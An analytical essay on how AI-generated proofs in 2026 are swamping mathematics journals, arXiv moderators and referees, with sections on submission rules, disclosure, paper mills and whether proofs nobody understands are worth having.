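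Submissions have grown much faster in some fields than in others. Harlev (2026), in *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, finds from data through August that monthly submissions have almost doubled since 2025 in combinatorics and metric geometry, the most affected fields. Submissions in algebraic geometry have grown less, but the latest months look similar. Harlev, a doctoral student at Cornell, expects queueing theory to follow. In early June, researchers at a conference in that field mostly thought that AI could not yet solve its interesting problems. GPT-5.6 then proved a fairly well-known conjecture for Harlev from a single prompt.

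Figures from journals are harder to find. The Scholarly Kitchen (2026), a publishing blog, reports that journals on the ScholarOne submission system received 33% more manuscripts in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, compared with growth of 17% the year before. The 2026 figure covers all subjects and predates that summer's models. In June, Scientific American reported that editors of mathematics journals were receiving more AI proofs than they could vet, but gave no number.

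*On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) gives the most detailed account. Kretschmer served on the committee that chose papers for SODA 2027, a leading computer science conference on algorithms, which received about 50% more submissions than expected. Of the 42 papers that Kretschmer had to review, at least 12 were low-quality and relied heavily on AI. Without the surge, Kretschmer would have had about 28 papers, so these 12 would account for most of the extra 14, though one reviewer's papers may not be typical of the conference.

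Kretschmer could reject six of the 12 immediately. The others were harder to detect, and one received positive scores from experts who read its polished opening pages and did not notice that the later proofs were empty. The conference does not require reviewers to read past the first ten pages.

### How much of the growth comes from AI

*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) gives totals for all of arXiv of 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions grew by about 10% a year for the first eight years and about 40% a year for the next two. As a rough estimate, growth at the earlier rate would have produced about 24,700 submissions in September 2026, so nearly two in five of the actual submissions were in excess of the earlier trend.

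AI use probably explains most of this excess, and the true figure could be higher, because the old trend includes almost two years in which people already had ChatGPT. A boom in research about AI explains only part of the excess. 闻乐 (2026), writing for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, notes that submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in the two years, but the other categories also roughly doubled.

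At a growth rate of 10% a year, the monthly number of mathematics papers would have risen by about 5% between January and August, but it rose by 56%. Some of the difference could be seasonal. In their audit of arXiv papers, Gehrunger and colleagues found that more than a quarter of those from August and September disclosed some use of AI. If that share applies to the 6,307 mathematics papers from August, about 1,600 of them disclosed AI use, compared with a rise of about 2,270 in the monthly total since January. But people would have written many of those 1,600 papers anyway, and other people will have used AI without saying so.

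The additional papers that AI makes possible need not be slop. Craven imagines a mathematician who writes every line of a paper herself but finishes in half the time because she uses a model to search the literature, find a counterexample to a false step and speed up a program. Harlev does not know how much of the growth is slop, but suspects that some of it is. Good papers need referees too, so the distinction matters less to an overworked editor.

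### Why more authors do not bring more referees

Mathematicians referee other people's papers partly because they want someone to referee theirs. If every paper needs two reports and its author writes two for other people, the supply of reports can in principle keep up with any number of papers.

AI upsets the balance between submissions and referees because it reduces the time needed to write a paper much more than the time needed to referee one. Craven could probably produce two papers a day on minor but useful topics, and read them carefully enough that any remaining errors would be subtle. If a referee needs 15 hours per paper, as in the earlier example, one day's papers would take other people 30 hours to referee, even with only one referee per paper.

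Many of the new authors also cannot referee. According to Craven, editors choose referees they know or search for people who have published in the area. They will not ask someone known for mass-producing papers with AI, though they may unknowingly ask someone whose papers a model wrote. Editors therefore send the requests to recognised experts, who have less reason to accept when the author can never referee their papers in return.

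Some referees in other fields already seem to be having AI write their reports. *Flooded Zones Part 1* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) describes an analysis of ICLR, a large machine learning conference, in which the makers of the AI detector Pangram classified 21% of the reviews as entirely AI-generated. Mathematicians may do this less, but a count of completed reports would not show how many were written by AI.

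Craven asks why AI output should go to journals at all. A publication helps a person get a job or a grant, while an AI company gains more from a press release. Keeping company releases such as OpenAI's 722 manuscripts out of journals would spare referees some work but would not affect the individuals who use AI to advance their careers, who have the strongest reason to submit.

### The rules so far

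Most of the new rules come from arXiv, whose volunteer moderators felt the increase first.

| Organisation | Date | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | October 2025 | Accepts review articles and position papers in computer science only after peer review |
| London Mathematical Society | November 2025 | Authors must declare any AI use; referees and editors may not use AI to review manuscripts |
| arXiv | 21 January 2026 | New authors need an endorsement from an existing author; an academic email address is no longer enough |
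| arXiv | May 2026 | Authors who submit unchecked AI output face a one-year suspension |
| arXiv | 1 October 2026 | Each person may make two submissions per calendar month and have three active at a time |
| *Annals of Mathematics* | In force by late 2026 | Every manuscript must include an AI use declaration |

These rules ban unchecked AI output and machine refereeing, and otherwise rely on disclosure and limits on the number of submissions. None of them bans mathematics made with AI or requires a formal proof. The Decoder reports that arXiv may extend its computer science rule to other fields if they receive a similar influx of papers.

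arXiv imposes the suspension only when there is "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", according to its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, quoted in CERN Courier (2026). Examples include citations to papers that do not exist and a leftover instruction from the model to fill in real numbers. Thomas Dietterich, who announced the penalty for arXiv, said that after the suspension, authors would have to get each paper accepted by a peer-reviewed venue before posting it. Sigurðsson, however, says that arXiv imposes this condition only in some cases and typically lifts it after three papers.

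A plausible but wrong proof with genuine references would not meet that threshold. The suspension therefore punishes carelessness, which is easy to prove, and does little about the papers that take referees the most time. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* reports doubts that arXiv can enforce the rule, so even careless authors may escape suspension.

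The monthly cap is easier to enforce, because arXiv only has to count. Dietterich told Gault (2026) that a small proportion of authors were taking up a disproportionate share of moderators' time with low-quality papers, and that good papers could wait days or weeks as a result. Rejected submissions count towards the cap. But the cap applies only to the person who submits a paper, so the astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns submitting. It is also generous by mathematicians' standards, since 3,154 people could have submitted all 6,307 of August's mathematics papers with at most two each.

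In October, the cap's first month, arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). October is a day longer than September, so the daily rate rose only about 1%. Submissions had grown by roughly 5% a month between March and September, so the cap may have slowed the growth, though one month is not enough to tell.

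Avasthi (2026) objects that the amount of science entering the record now depends on how much time volunteers have rather than on how much science people do. This is true, but volunteers' time was also limited before the cap. Without the cap, everyone's papers would wait longer, including those of people who post once a year. Boboris presents the cap as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools.

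The London Mathematical Society's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) has the broader disclosure rule of the two journal policies. Authors must name any tool they used to generate ideas, do calculations, construct or check proofs, or improve the language, and explain what it did. Under the policy, uploading a manuscript to an AI tool for review is misconduct, and referees may use AI only to polish a report they have already written. Editors therefore cannot use the AI screen that Tao recommends, even to find papers that are obviously wrong. Authors can still run such a check themselves before submitting.

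Annals of Mathematics' *Submission Guidelines* require less disclosure about language but more about the mathematics. Authors must describe any idea or proof that a tool contributed and say where it appears in the paper. This is more useful to a referee than a general acknowledgement because it shows which pages to read most carefully.

The *Annals of Mathematics* accepts computer-assisted proofs only for theorems of exceptional importance, according to its *Editorial Board* page. The human part of such a proof reduces the problem to one a computer can handle, and referees check it in the usual way. They may not check the computer part line by line, but they examine the precautions against mistakes, such as making the code easy to inspect or repeating calculations. The journal prints the human part and puts the code and its output online.

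This fits a proof in which people supply the argument and a computer works through the cases. It does not fit Alpöge's Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which came without a readable paper for referees to check or the journal to print. The *Annals* could change the policy to accept proofs checked only by a kernel, but it would still have to decide what to print. The mathematicians who met at Harvard in October did not settle these questions, and Harvard CMSA lists publication as a possible topic for a later summit.

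Websites that collect solutions, such as the Erdős problems site, have the same shortage of volunteer experts on a smaller scale.

### Mandatory disclosure

SODA already had a disclosure rule, but Kretschmer calls it effectively useless. The rule was vague and had many loopholes, authors who broke it rarely faced discipline, and few of those who followed it gave enough detail to help a reviewer. In one case, the authors admitted in their reply to the reviewers that they had never read their own paper. They had submitted it to see whether AI-generated work could get past human referees, and they intended to use the reviews to train their system.

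Kretschmer concludes that journals and conferences urgently need to require detailed disclosure. Psychology and medicine have had to confront results that nobody could reproduce. Proofs protected mathematicians from this problem, so they never had to make research ethics central to their training. Kretschmer thinks authors should err on the side of giving more detail than readers need. The essay does this itself, stating that Kretschmer used GPT-5.6 Sol to find examples, search for legal precedents, recall words and help with the bibliography, but not to write.

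Nobody can verify a disclosure. An author can rewrite a model's text until no detector recognises it, and an AI-generated idea leaves no trace. Suppose that AI supplied the main proof in 40 of 100 papers and that half of those authors admit it. Of the 80 papers without a disclosure, 20 still have an AI-generated proof. A referee who sees no disclosure can therefore lower the probability that AI supplied the main proof from 40% to 25%, which is hardly enough to justify reading less carefully. More detailed disclosure forms would not help when authors leave them blank.

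But a disclosure rule can be worth having even if it catches few people. Referees can use the 20 honest disclosures to decide where to concentrate, especially if the disclosures take the form that the *Annals* requires. An editor also has clear grounds to punish a false declaration if the truth comes out later, as it did with the authors who had not read their paper. Kretschmer does not claim that disclosure would solve every problem, and it cannot reduce the number of submissions. It would help referees use their time better, provided that editors do not treat an honest disclosure as a reason to reject the paper.

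### Paper mills that sell correct theorems

A paper mill is a business that produces fake research papers and sells them to people who want publications. In *A new type of paper mill* (2026), Dolores-Cuenca, a postdoctoral researcher at Yonsei University in South Korea, cites an estimate that mills account for at least 2% of submissions across the sciences. Dolores-Cuenca warns that AI could allow mills to produce correct papers.

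Such a mill would train one system to recognise important mathematical questions and produce them in bulk. Other systems would try to answer them, and most attempts could fail as long as a few succeeded. Another system would formalise the proofs to filter out mistakes, and the mill would sell authorship of those that passed.

The costs do not look prohibitive. If each attempt cost $100, within the range Tao gives for First Proof, and 6% succeeded, as in OpenAI's October attempts, the mill would spend about $1,700 per solved problem. OpenAI used an internal model on problems that people had already posed. A mill could improve its success rate by choosing questions that were easy for its solver, though it would then have more trouble convincing editors that the answers mattered.

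Dolores-Cuenca asked experts at two conferences whether this could happen, hoping to hear that it was impossible. Some thought it plausible within a few years and could not think of a way for journals to detect it. Some had students working on algorithms to predict important problems. Nobody appears to have found such a mill yet, so the risk of someone combining existing tools in this way remains hypothetical.

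Referees would do little to stop a good paper mill, because they check whether a paper is right and interesting, and the mill's papers would be both. Journals don't check whether authors understand their paper or bought it. Tao suggests that authors should be able to give a clear talk. That test would catch some buyers, but Dolores-Cuenca points out that a speaker may give a poor talk just because they are nervous, inexperienced or working in a second language. A private conversation with an editor would be fairer but would take up more of an expert's time.

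### Who should do the work

DSHR's Blog compares the flood of papers to an attack on a computer network in which someone sends requests that take little effort to make and a lot to answer. Its author helped design a protocol, LOCKSS, that defends against such attacks by making each request take more effort to send than to answer. By the same principle, submitting a paper to a journal should take more work than reviewing it, as it used to for almost every mathematics paper.

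| Remedy | Who does or pays for the extra work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly cap | Authors, who have to wait or choose their best papers | Groups can take turns submitting |
| Detailed disclosure | Authors | Dishonest authors can leave things out |
| Formal proof | Authors, or their AI tools | An expert still has to read the statement |
| Endorsement of new authors | Established authors | It uses the time of people who are already busy |
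| AI screening | Journals | It misses errors and sometimes rejects good papers |
| Paid checking and exposition | Companies | Money does not create more specialists |
| Posting papers without refereeing them | Readers | Every serious reader has to repeat the check |

Requiring a formal proof fits the principle less well as autoformalisation gets easier, because the extra work for the author may soon be only another prompt. The requirement can still be worthwhile even when it takes the author no effort, because it saves the referee from checking the steps. Disclosure takes an honest author perhaps an hour and does not deter anyone who is prepared to lie.

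The Leiden Declaration suggests outside review before submission, but that would still need a reviewer. Companies can pay for some of this work, as AGMAI asks, but it is hard to make them responsible for papers their customers produce.

Leaving the checking to readers makes sense for papers that few people will use. Suppose two referees would spend 15 hours each on a paper, while a reader who wants to rely on it would spend 10 hours checking it. Refereeing takes 30 hours, so it saves time only if more than three people would otherwise check the paper. One commenter on Dolores-Cuenca's post expects journals to publish a tiny fraction of all papers and leave the rest in repositories. This would protect referees, but it could hurt young mathematicians unless hiring committees stopped relying on journal publications.

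### Measuring the strain on referees

Submissions have probably outgrown the supply of referees in combinatorics, where the number of papers has almost doubled and the number of experts cannot have grown as fast. The evidence of a shortage is stronger for arXiv's moderators, who face record submissions. They and arXiv's staff also faced almost 9,000 support tickets in September alone. Journals could settle whether referees are in short supply by publishing a few figures they probably already have.

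The most direct measure of whether submissions have outgrown the supply of referees would be the share of invited referees who decline. If half of them accept, an editor needs four invitations to get two reports. If only a quarter accept, the editor needs eight. If the number of papers also rose by 50%, editors would have to send three times as many invitations. Separate figures for each field would help identify the cause. If refusals rose in combinatorics several months before they rose in algebraic geometry, the increase in papers would be a more likely explanation than a general loss of goodwill.

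Waiting times matter most to authors, but they can be misleading. A journal that rejects more papers without refereeing them will report faster decisions, even if refereed papers take longer. Journals should therefore publish separate waiting times for refereed and unrefereed papers, along with the share of papers in each group.

Corrections after publication would show whether tired referees let more mistakes through, but they can take years to appear. An audit like the one by Gehrunger and colleagues could give an earlier answer. It could check the preprint and the published version of each paper in the same way and count how many major errors were corrected between the two, though authors find some of them without a referee's help. If most were corrected in papers accepted in 2024 but only a few in papers accepted in 2026, review would be failing even if every paper still had two reports.

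## Whether a correct proof that nobody understands is worth having

Mathematicians would still disagree about what AI-generated proofs are worth even if every one were correct and journals had enough referees. People on both sides appeal to *On proof and progress in mathematics*, a 1994 essay by the American topologist William Thurston.

### Thurston's measure of progress

In an essay, Thurston judged mathematicians' work by whether it "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively about math", rather than by whether it fills a quota of theorems and proofs. Tao quotes this to argue that a correct and readable proof contributes little until other mathematicians absorb it. Weinreich takes another idea from the essay, that practising mathematics is an end in itself, and concludes that mathematicians should do it without AI.

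The sentence Tao quotes is about what people come to understand, and a good explanation of a machine's proof could give them that understanding. The sentence therefore does not support total opposition to AI. To rule out such explanations, Weinreich must also claim that people properly understand only what they write themselves.

The essay also describes how correct theorems can damage a field. Early in his career Thurston proved a series of major results about foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a few years mathematicians were leaving the subject and advising others to avoid it, because they thought he would soon leave little to prove. Thurston believed that plenty of good questions remained. He blamed papers that were hard for outsiders to follow, and his own assumption that people mainly wanted answers, when they also wanted to understand the subject themselves and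 get credit for theorems. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into explaining the background, and many others took up the subject.

This is one man's account of one field. But the mathematician who proved those theorems understood them, and a company that releases hundreds of results nobody can explain could drive mathematicians out of a field faster.

### A theorem that Cheng had already proved

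The Danus experiment, which prompted Weinreich's essay, shows what an AI-written paper gives a reader who already understands the theorem. The problem concerns matroids, which are finite sets with a rule for which subsets count as independent. Any list of vectors gives a matroid, but some matroids don't come from vectors. When one does, geometers can build a smooth space from it and study the space's tangent bundle, which records the directions in which one can move from each point. In *Tangent classes for matroid building sets*, Cheng (2026) defined an algebraic substitute for the tangent bundle that exists for all matroids, including those with no such space.

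In May 2026 Cheng told Liu that the paper was finished and that GPT-5.5 Pro could not prove its main results. According to Liu, Cheng agreed to delay posting it so they could test other systems on the problem. Three runs of Rethlas, an earlier system from the same team, produced drafts that its own checker rejected. Danus then worked on the problem for about 50 hours over five days in June. In Danus, a lead agent divides the work among other agents, seven in this case, and a checker must approve each statement before other agents can rely on it.

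Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Tangent classes of matroids and wonderful compactifications*, reproduce the paper that Danus wrote, with an appendix by Guoxiong Gao and Liu. Danus first solved an easier version of the problem, which allows fractions where the intended version requires whole numbers. The prompt used one symbol for both. People gave no mathematical help except to point this out, and Danus then extended its proof to the intended version. Cheng and Liu checked the paper and found one lemma without a valid argument. The lemma is true, and Cheng's own paper has a short proof of it.

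Only the main theorems in Danus's result match Cheng's, although Weinreich describes it as an equivalent proof. Cheng started from a formula for how a tangent bundle changes when geometers modify a space by "blowing up" part of it, while Danus started from a different known construction, by Berget, Eur, Spink and Tseng. Danus also relied on an earlier public paper of Cheng's for part of the argument, so withholding the new paper did not remove Cheng's influence.

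The Danus paper is hard to read. The checker approved 3,157 statements. The final theorem and its supporting results needed 664 of them, and 629 of those do not appear in the paper as named results. Gao and Liu explain that a paper listing everything would be nearly unreadable, but that the shorter one skips steps and does not always explain new concepts. *Danus* (2026), the technical report on the system, adds that Danus tends to cite references that are sufficient for a proof rather than those that would give the simplest one.

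Cheng could repair the gap easily because Cheng already knew the theorem and why it held. Without Cheng's paper, specialists would have learned from the Danus paper that such a substitute very probably exists, which is worth knowing. They would still have had to find the missing argument and work out the motivation themselves.

### The Jacobian counterexample

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is much easier to check. The Jacobian determinant of a map is the factor by which it scales small volumes. If it is not zero at a point, the map is invertible near that point, so one can recover nearby inputs from their outputs. The conjecture was that a polynomial map whose determinant is the same non-zero constant everywhere must be invertible as a whole, with a polynomial inverse. This is true in one variable, because the only polynomials with a constant non-zero slope are the lines ax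 + b.

Alpöge's map takes three complex numbers x, y and z to the three numbers

f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy),

f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),

f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z.

A direct calculation shows that the determinant is always −2. But *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) lists three points that the map sends to (−1/4, 0, 0), namely (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2). At the second point, 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2, so f₁ = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. The other coordinates are just as easy to check. Since three inputs give the same output, the map has no inverse.

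*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed the counterexample with the proof assistant Isabelle by 20 July, within a day of the announcement. The announcement credited the mathematician Akhil Mathew with asking the question and the model Claude Fable with work that led to the counterexample. The conjecture remains open in two dimensions, the case Liu thinks experts mostly care about.

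The calculation settles the question in three dimensions without showing why such a map exists. On 21 July Tao (2026) published *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, written partly with AI help. According to *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026), David Speyer gave a geometric explanation two days later. The map sweeps out the tangent lines of a plane curve.

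A simpler map shows why this idea helps. It sends (t, s) to (t + s, t² + 2ts). For a fixed t, these points make up the tangent to the parabola y = x² at (t, t²). A point (a, b) lies on that tangent exactly when t² − 2at + b = 0. This quadratic in t usually has two solutions, so a typical point lies on two tangents and the map reaches it twice. The simpler map is not a counterexample, because its determinant is −2s, which is zero on the parabola. Alpöge's map has the same sort of overlap, but its determinant is constant.

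### What an explanation adds

Weinreich reads Tao's post as an attempt to show that mathematicians can still be useful by digesting results. Weinreich objects that when AI also supplies the explanation, people only carry messages, like the novice in the chess trick who relays moves between two masters.

The best reply is that someone who understands an explanation can answer questions that it didn't cover. Later work on the Jacobian conjecture suggests how much this matters. Anyone can turn the three-dimensional counterexample into a four-dimensional one without understanding it, by adding a coordinate that the map leaves unchanged. But as *Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps* (2026) points out, this doesn't change the number of inputs that share a typical output. Gao used the tangent-line idea instead and found, in every dimension above two, counterexamples that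 make this number as large as one likes.

This reply does not fully answer Weinreich, because Tao's readers may have learned more from Speyer's explanation than from the AI's. Follow-up papers are also weaker evidence than they used to be. Weinreich reports that tens of them appeared within a week, many written with a lot of AI help, so some of the people who wrote them may have understood very little.

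People also extended an AI's result about Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials, which encode information about matroids. One conjecture was that all their roots are real, and another was that they are log-concave, meaning that the square of each coefficient is at least the product of its two neighbours. A polynomial with positive coefficients and only real roots is log-concave, but the reverse fails, since 1 + x + x² is log-concave and has no real roots. *Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials of matroids need not be unimodal* (2026) records that Rethlas found a counterexample to the first conjecture in July, in just under five hours. The paper's human authors turned the construction into a general method and used it to refute both conjectures.

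Liu cites this as evidence that understanding still needs human experts, since Rethlas did not connect its construction to the second conjecture. But the prompt covered only the roots. The case is better evidence that an answer alone can leave valuable results undiscovered until someone studies how it works.

An unexplained answer can also make the explanation easier to find. *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, a September 2026 paper, starts from the polynomial x + x²y, extends it to x + x²y + x³z, and arrives at Alpöge's map up to a rescaling of the coordinates. Mathematicians could have tried this decades ago, but the attempt is much more attractive once they know that a counterexample exists.

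*The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn 2026) goes further, arguing that understanding and usefulness cannot be separated because people who lack understanding cannot work out what they need to know. This is too strong if it means that a proof is useless until someone understands it. The class number paper relies on a formal proof to get a new theorem, and its author did not need to follow OpenAI's manuscript. But the author knew enough number theory to see that an explicit constant was worth asking for. People can use a theorem without understanding its proof, but they need to understand the subject well enough to know what the theorem is good for.

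### Who gets rewarded

If explanations are so valuable, mathematicians have been rewarding the wrong people. Zibrowius thinks AI companies only took mathematicians' existing culture to its extreme, and points out that mathematicians can get a job by finishing a proof first but only get a compliment for explaining one. Few people apply for grants to find a proof of a known theorem that is easier to understand. At a 2012 panel discussion at Stanford, a young audience member asked how mathematics could become more like music, where people value performers as much as composers.

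Zibrowius is largely right about rewards, and Thurston complained about a credit-driven system in 1994. But Zibrowius's reading of the Leiden Declaration is weak evidence. Zibrowius takes its principle that results have named authors to mean that only being first matters, yet the same sentence makes those authors responsible for correctness, which has nothing to do with speed.

The conclusion about the companies doesn't follow either. Until recently, the first person to prove a hard theorem nearly always understood the proof, so a prize for being first also rewarded understanding. A company can now be first without anyone understanding the proof. It is following the old rules, but those rules were tolerable because they rewarded understanding, which they no longer do.

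Harlev used AI to solve a significant problem in queueing theory, checked the proof, and then spent three weeks refining it with an advisor until they found the idea that made the argument flow naturally. Partway through, Harlev began to worry that someone else would publish first. Harlev calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off writing carefully but anyone who does so alone falls behind.

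Harlev wants organisations to change what they reward without waiting for a consensus. In this year's job advertisements, hiring committees would name the activities they expect to stay valuable, and give them real weight. Journals and conferences would do the same in their reviewing guidelines. Each organisation would choose its own list, and the profession would learn from the results.

A small bonus for good writing would not make up for the time it takes. Suppose that getting and checking an AI-generated proof takes one week, and refining it takes three more. In 12 weeks a mathematician can publish 12 rough papers or three refined ones, so a committee would have to value a refined paper four times as highly as a rough one to make up the difference. Liu's own ranking also favors explanation, placing those who explain an AI-assisted proof above those who solved the problem with AI, and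 both far above those who built the tools.

Committees would also have to assess the applicant rather than the text, because a model can write the explanation too. A job interview would be a good time for the talk that Tao proposes as a test. Some mathematicians would welcome the change. In *What AI can do for math*, Tumpach (2026) describes immense relief when OpenAI released its manuscripts, because publication counts would stop mattering and there would be time to think deeply again.

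### Withholding acceptance

*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) proposes a stricter remedy. Gamburd, a mathematician at the City University of New York, distinguishes a demonstration, which shows a person why a theorem is true, from a certificate, which only makes it certain. Under Gamburd's rule, a result would become part of mathematics only once someone understands it and can explain to others why it holds. Journals, prize committees and other mathematicians would enforce the rule by withholding acceptance. Gamburd thinks companies need this acceptance and cannot produce it themselves.

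The rule allows proofs found with AI's help. Tristan Buckmaster, who worked with Alpöge and AI tools on the equations of fluid flow, explained the main ideas of one of their proofs to Tao in a half-hour phone call. Gamburd counts that proof as legible, regardless of how it was found.

Mathematicians already rely on many theorems whose proofs they have not read. Gamburd compares that trust to a promissory note, which anyone with the right training could redeem by reading the proof. By that comparison, a proof that nobody can read is more like an article of faith. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which came two months after Gamburd's essay, tests this distinction well. Its 17 million lines of Lean would take about 142,000 hours to read at 30 seconds a line, or 71 years of full-time work. But accepting the proof does not require faith, because anyone with the code and enough computing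 power can run the check.

Taken literally, Gamburd's rule would require mathematicians to act as if the Riemann hypothesis were still open, even though many published theorems that assume it now hold unconditionally. I think mathematicians should accept a certified theorem as true but save the credit for whoever explains its proof. Journals could record the theorem and let others build on it, but reserve their pages for an explanation, and prize committees could reserve their money for whoever provides one. This would give people a reason to explain the proof, which they may lack if everyone treats the problem as finished.

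### Whether AI could supply the understanding

AI systems may soon write good explanations themselves. Pharos, the successor to Danus, has already done some of the conceptual work that Rethlas did not do in July. Two mathematicians, Shelley and Bosch, had related bounds for two problems, one about networks of geodesics and one about colliding particles. Bosch suggested that the problems might share a framework. According to Liu, Pharos found a definition that covered both and wrote a manuscript within an hour. The two mathematicians then spent several days simplifying the proof with Claude Fable.

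A clear explanation is useful only if it changes what the reader can do, and Tao's experience is a reason to doubt that easier reading always helps. As a young mathematician, he covered a difficult 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes. Struggling through such papers taught him how Bourgain thought, and he later sought them out. A model that explained each step on request might have spared him the frustration but also kept him from learning this. But other readers may have given up on Bourgain's papers and would have learned more from a model.

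Researchers could test this by giving some graduate students an AI-written explanation of a recent theorem, giving others one by a human expert, and having a third group write their own from the bare proof. A month later, all of them would try a related problem without AI, such as constructing a Jacobian counterexample with more inputs per output. The study would need about 100 students per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 40% and 60%. Weinreich's claim about writing would gain support if the students who wrote their own explanations did best by a wide margin. If those who read the AI's explanation did as well as the rest, the case for insisting on human explanations would be much weaker.

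Evidence from research would take longer to gather. Researchers could sort follow-up papers by whether they use the idea of a proof, as Gao did, or only its conclusion, and interview the authors to find out whether they can explain the idea without a model. For the Riemann hypothesis, they could look for a mathematician who uses an idea from Alpöge's proof on a different problem.

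## Whether mathematicians could stop AI use by refusing it

Mathematicians who object to AI-generated proofs can decline to produce, check or praise them. Whether refusal could succeed depends on the aim. Some opponents want to stop AI mathematics altogether, which would require almost everyone to refuse. Others want a protected space where people work without AI, which a few hundred people could create. Others want to deny AI companies the prestige and expert labour that mathematicians give them.

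### How many mathematicians already use AI

AI use grew quickly during 2026, at least among authors who disclose it. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* used a language model to find disclosures in 32,944 mathematics papers posted on arXiv between 1 March and 20 August. *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* (Abrishami, 2026) reported a similar count for Epoch AI. For *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026), a professor at Ghent University, personally opened every new paper in classical analysis and representation theory during one week in September.

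| Count | Period in 2026 | Disclosed any AI use | Disclosed AI use for the mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* | March | 5% | 1% |
| *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* | 1–20 August | 24% | 14% |
| Abrishami | August | 25% | 6% (substantial contributions only) |
| De Bie | 14–18 September | 40% | 35% |

The figures for mathematical use differ partly because the definitions differ. For example, *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* includes formalisation in its definition. De Bie also counted at a later date and covered only two fields.

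Actual AI use is probably higher than disclosed use. De Bie found no AI statement in 85 of the 152 papers, and only six stated that their authors had used no AI. If all the statements are true, the share of papers that used AI for the mathematics could be from 35% to 91%.

Many mathematicians who use AI would rather not. MIT doctoral students Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs for *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026). They distributed the form through colleagues and call the result an informal temperature check. According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), more than half of those who used AI for research did not enjoy it, and about 17% of all respondents paid $200 a month for it. Of the 181 who answered a question about paying for subscriptions, 62% used their own money.

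The survey left out professors. An anonymous online poll in November was open to anyone who had published in a mathematics journal in the past five years. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, noted that this excludes people who have finished graduate school but have only submitted a preprint.

### Why people use a tool they dislike

One respondent to the MIT survey strongly preferred never to use AI in mathematics but felt pressure to keep up with people who did. This person would strictly follow a field-wide rule on AI use, and might use even less than it allowed. The table gives invented payoffs for someone in this position. The payoffs combine career prospects with enjoyment of the work, and higher numbers are better.

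| One mathematician's choice | Most others abstain | Most others use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | 3 | 0 |
| Use AI, with no penalty | 4 | 2 |
| Use AI, with an expected penalty of 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Without a penalty, each mathematician does better by using AI, whatever the others do. They therefore all use it and each get a payoff of 2, although each would get 3 if they all abstained.

Now suppose that journals or universities punish AI use, so that a user loses 1.5 on average. If most others abstain, abstaining is now the better choice, since it gives 3 and using AI gives only 2.5. But if most others use AI, a mathematician does better by breaking the rule and getting 0.5 than by abstaining and getting 0.

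The same rule can therefore keep people from using AI where most already abstain, but fail to make them stop where most use it. If the payoffs change at a constant rate as more people use AI, the tipping point in this example comes when half of the others use it. Once everyone uses AI, one person would stop only if the expected penalty were above 2. So a rule might work better in numerical analysis, where 2% of papers from March to August disclosed using AI for mathematics, than in combinatorics, where 12% did.

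Not everyone has these payoffs. Someone who cares enough about working without AI will abstain even if no one else does. Other respondents said AI made them much more productive, and one wanted to know the answers, however they were found. A rule against AI would only make such people worse off, so they have no reason to support it.

### Early-career mathematicians

Doctoral students and postdocs take the greatest risk whether they use AI or not. One student who avoided AI reported that many others used it and had more publications. Students who use it may lose standing with opponents such as Lazić, and perhaps some of their own ability. One respondent had begun asking AI to explain difficult arguments and found each new one harder to work through alone. Some students have little choice because their advisors expect them to use AI heavily.

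Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reports that 76.3% of the survey's respondents expected it to become harder to get an academic post. Brandenberger and colleagues found that 69.9% had, over the previous couple of months, become less likely to stay in academic mathematics. They collected almost all the answers before OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts.

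Tenured professors risk much less than students do by refusing to use AI, and they sit on the hiring committees that decide how to judge a short publication list. They need to change how they hire before asking students to refuse it too.

### Detection and honesty

An expected penalty of 1.5 could be a 25% chance of losing 6 or a 5% chance of losing 30. When AI use is harder to detect, the punishment has to be harsher to keep the expected penalty the same, which makes it worse for anyone wrongly accused.

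It is easier to estimate how common AI-written text is than to prove that one author used it. *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 1.1 million papers from 2020 to 2024. It found likely increases in AI use of 22% in computer science and up to 9% in mathematics, according to Scimex's *Which scientists are using AI-generated language in their research papers?* Field-wide estimates like these do not identify which authors used AI, and they miss anyone who took only ideas from a model.

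In *多家期刊拒绝人工智能参与撰写稿件，润色也不行*, 钟 (2026) reports that several Chinese journals outside mathematics now refuse papers that AI has written or even polished. The editors of one, *Youth Journal* (青年学报), admit that they cannot fully screen for AI, even in articles they have already published. The bans were only days or weeks old when 钟 reported on them, too new to show whether authors would obey them.

Poor detection also hurts people who really abstain. The student with fewer publications doubted that others' disclosures were truthful. Another respondent feared for their reputation because people now assume that everyone uses AI unless shown otherwise.

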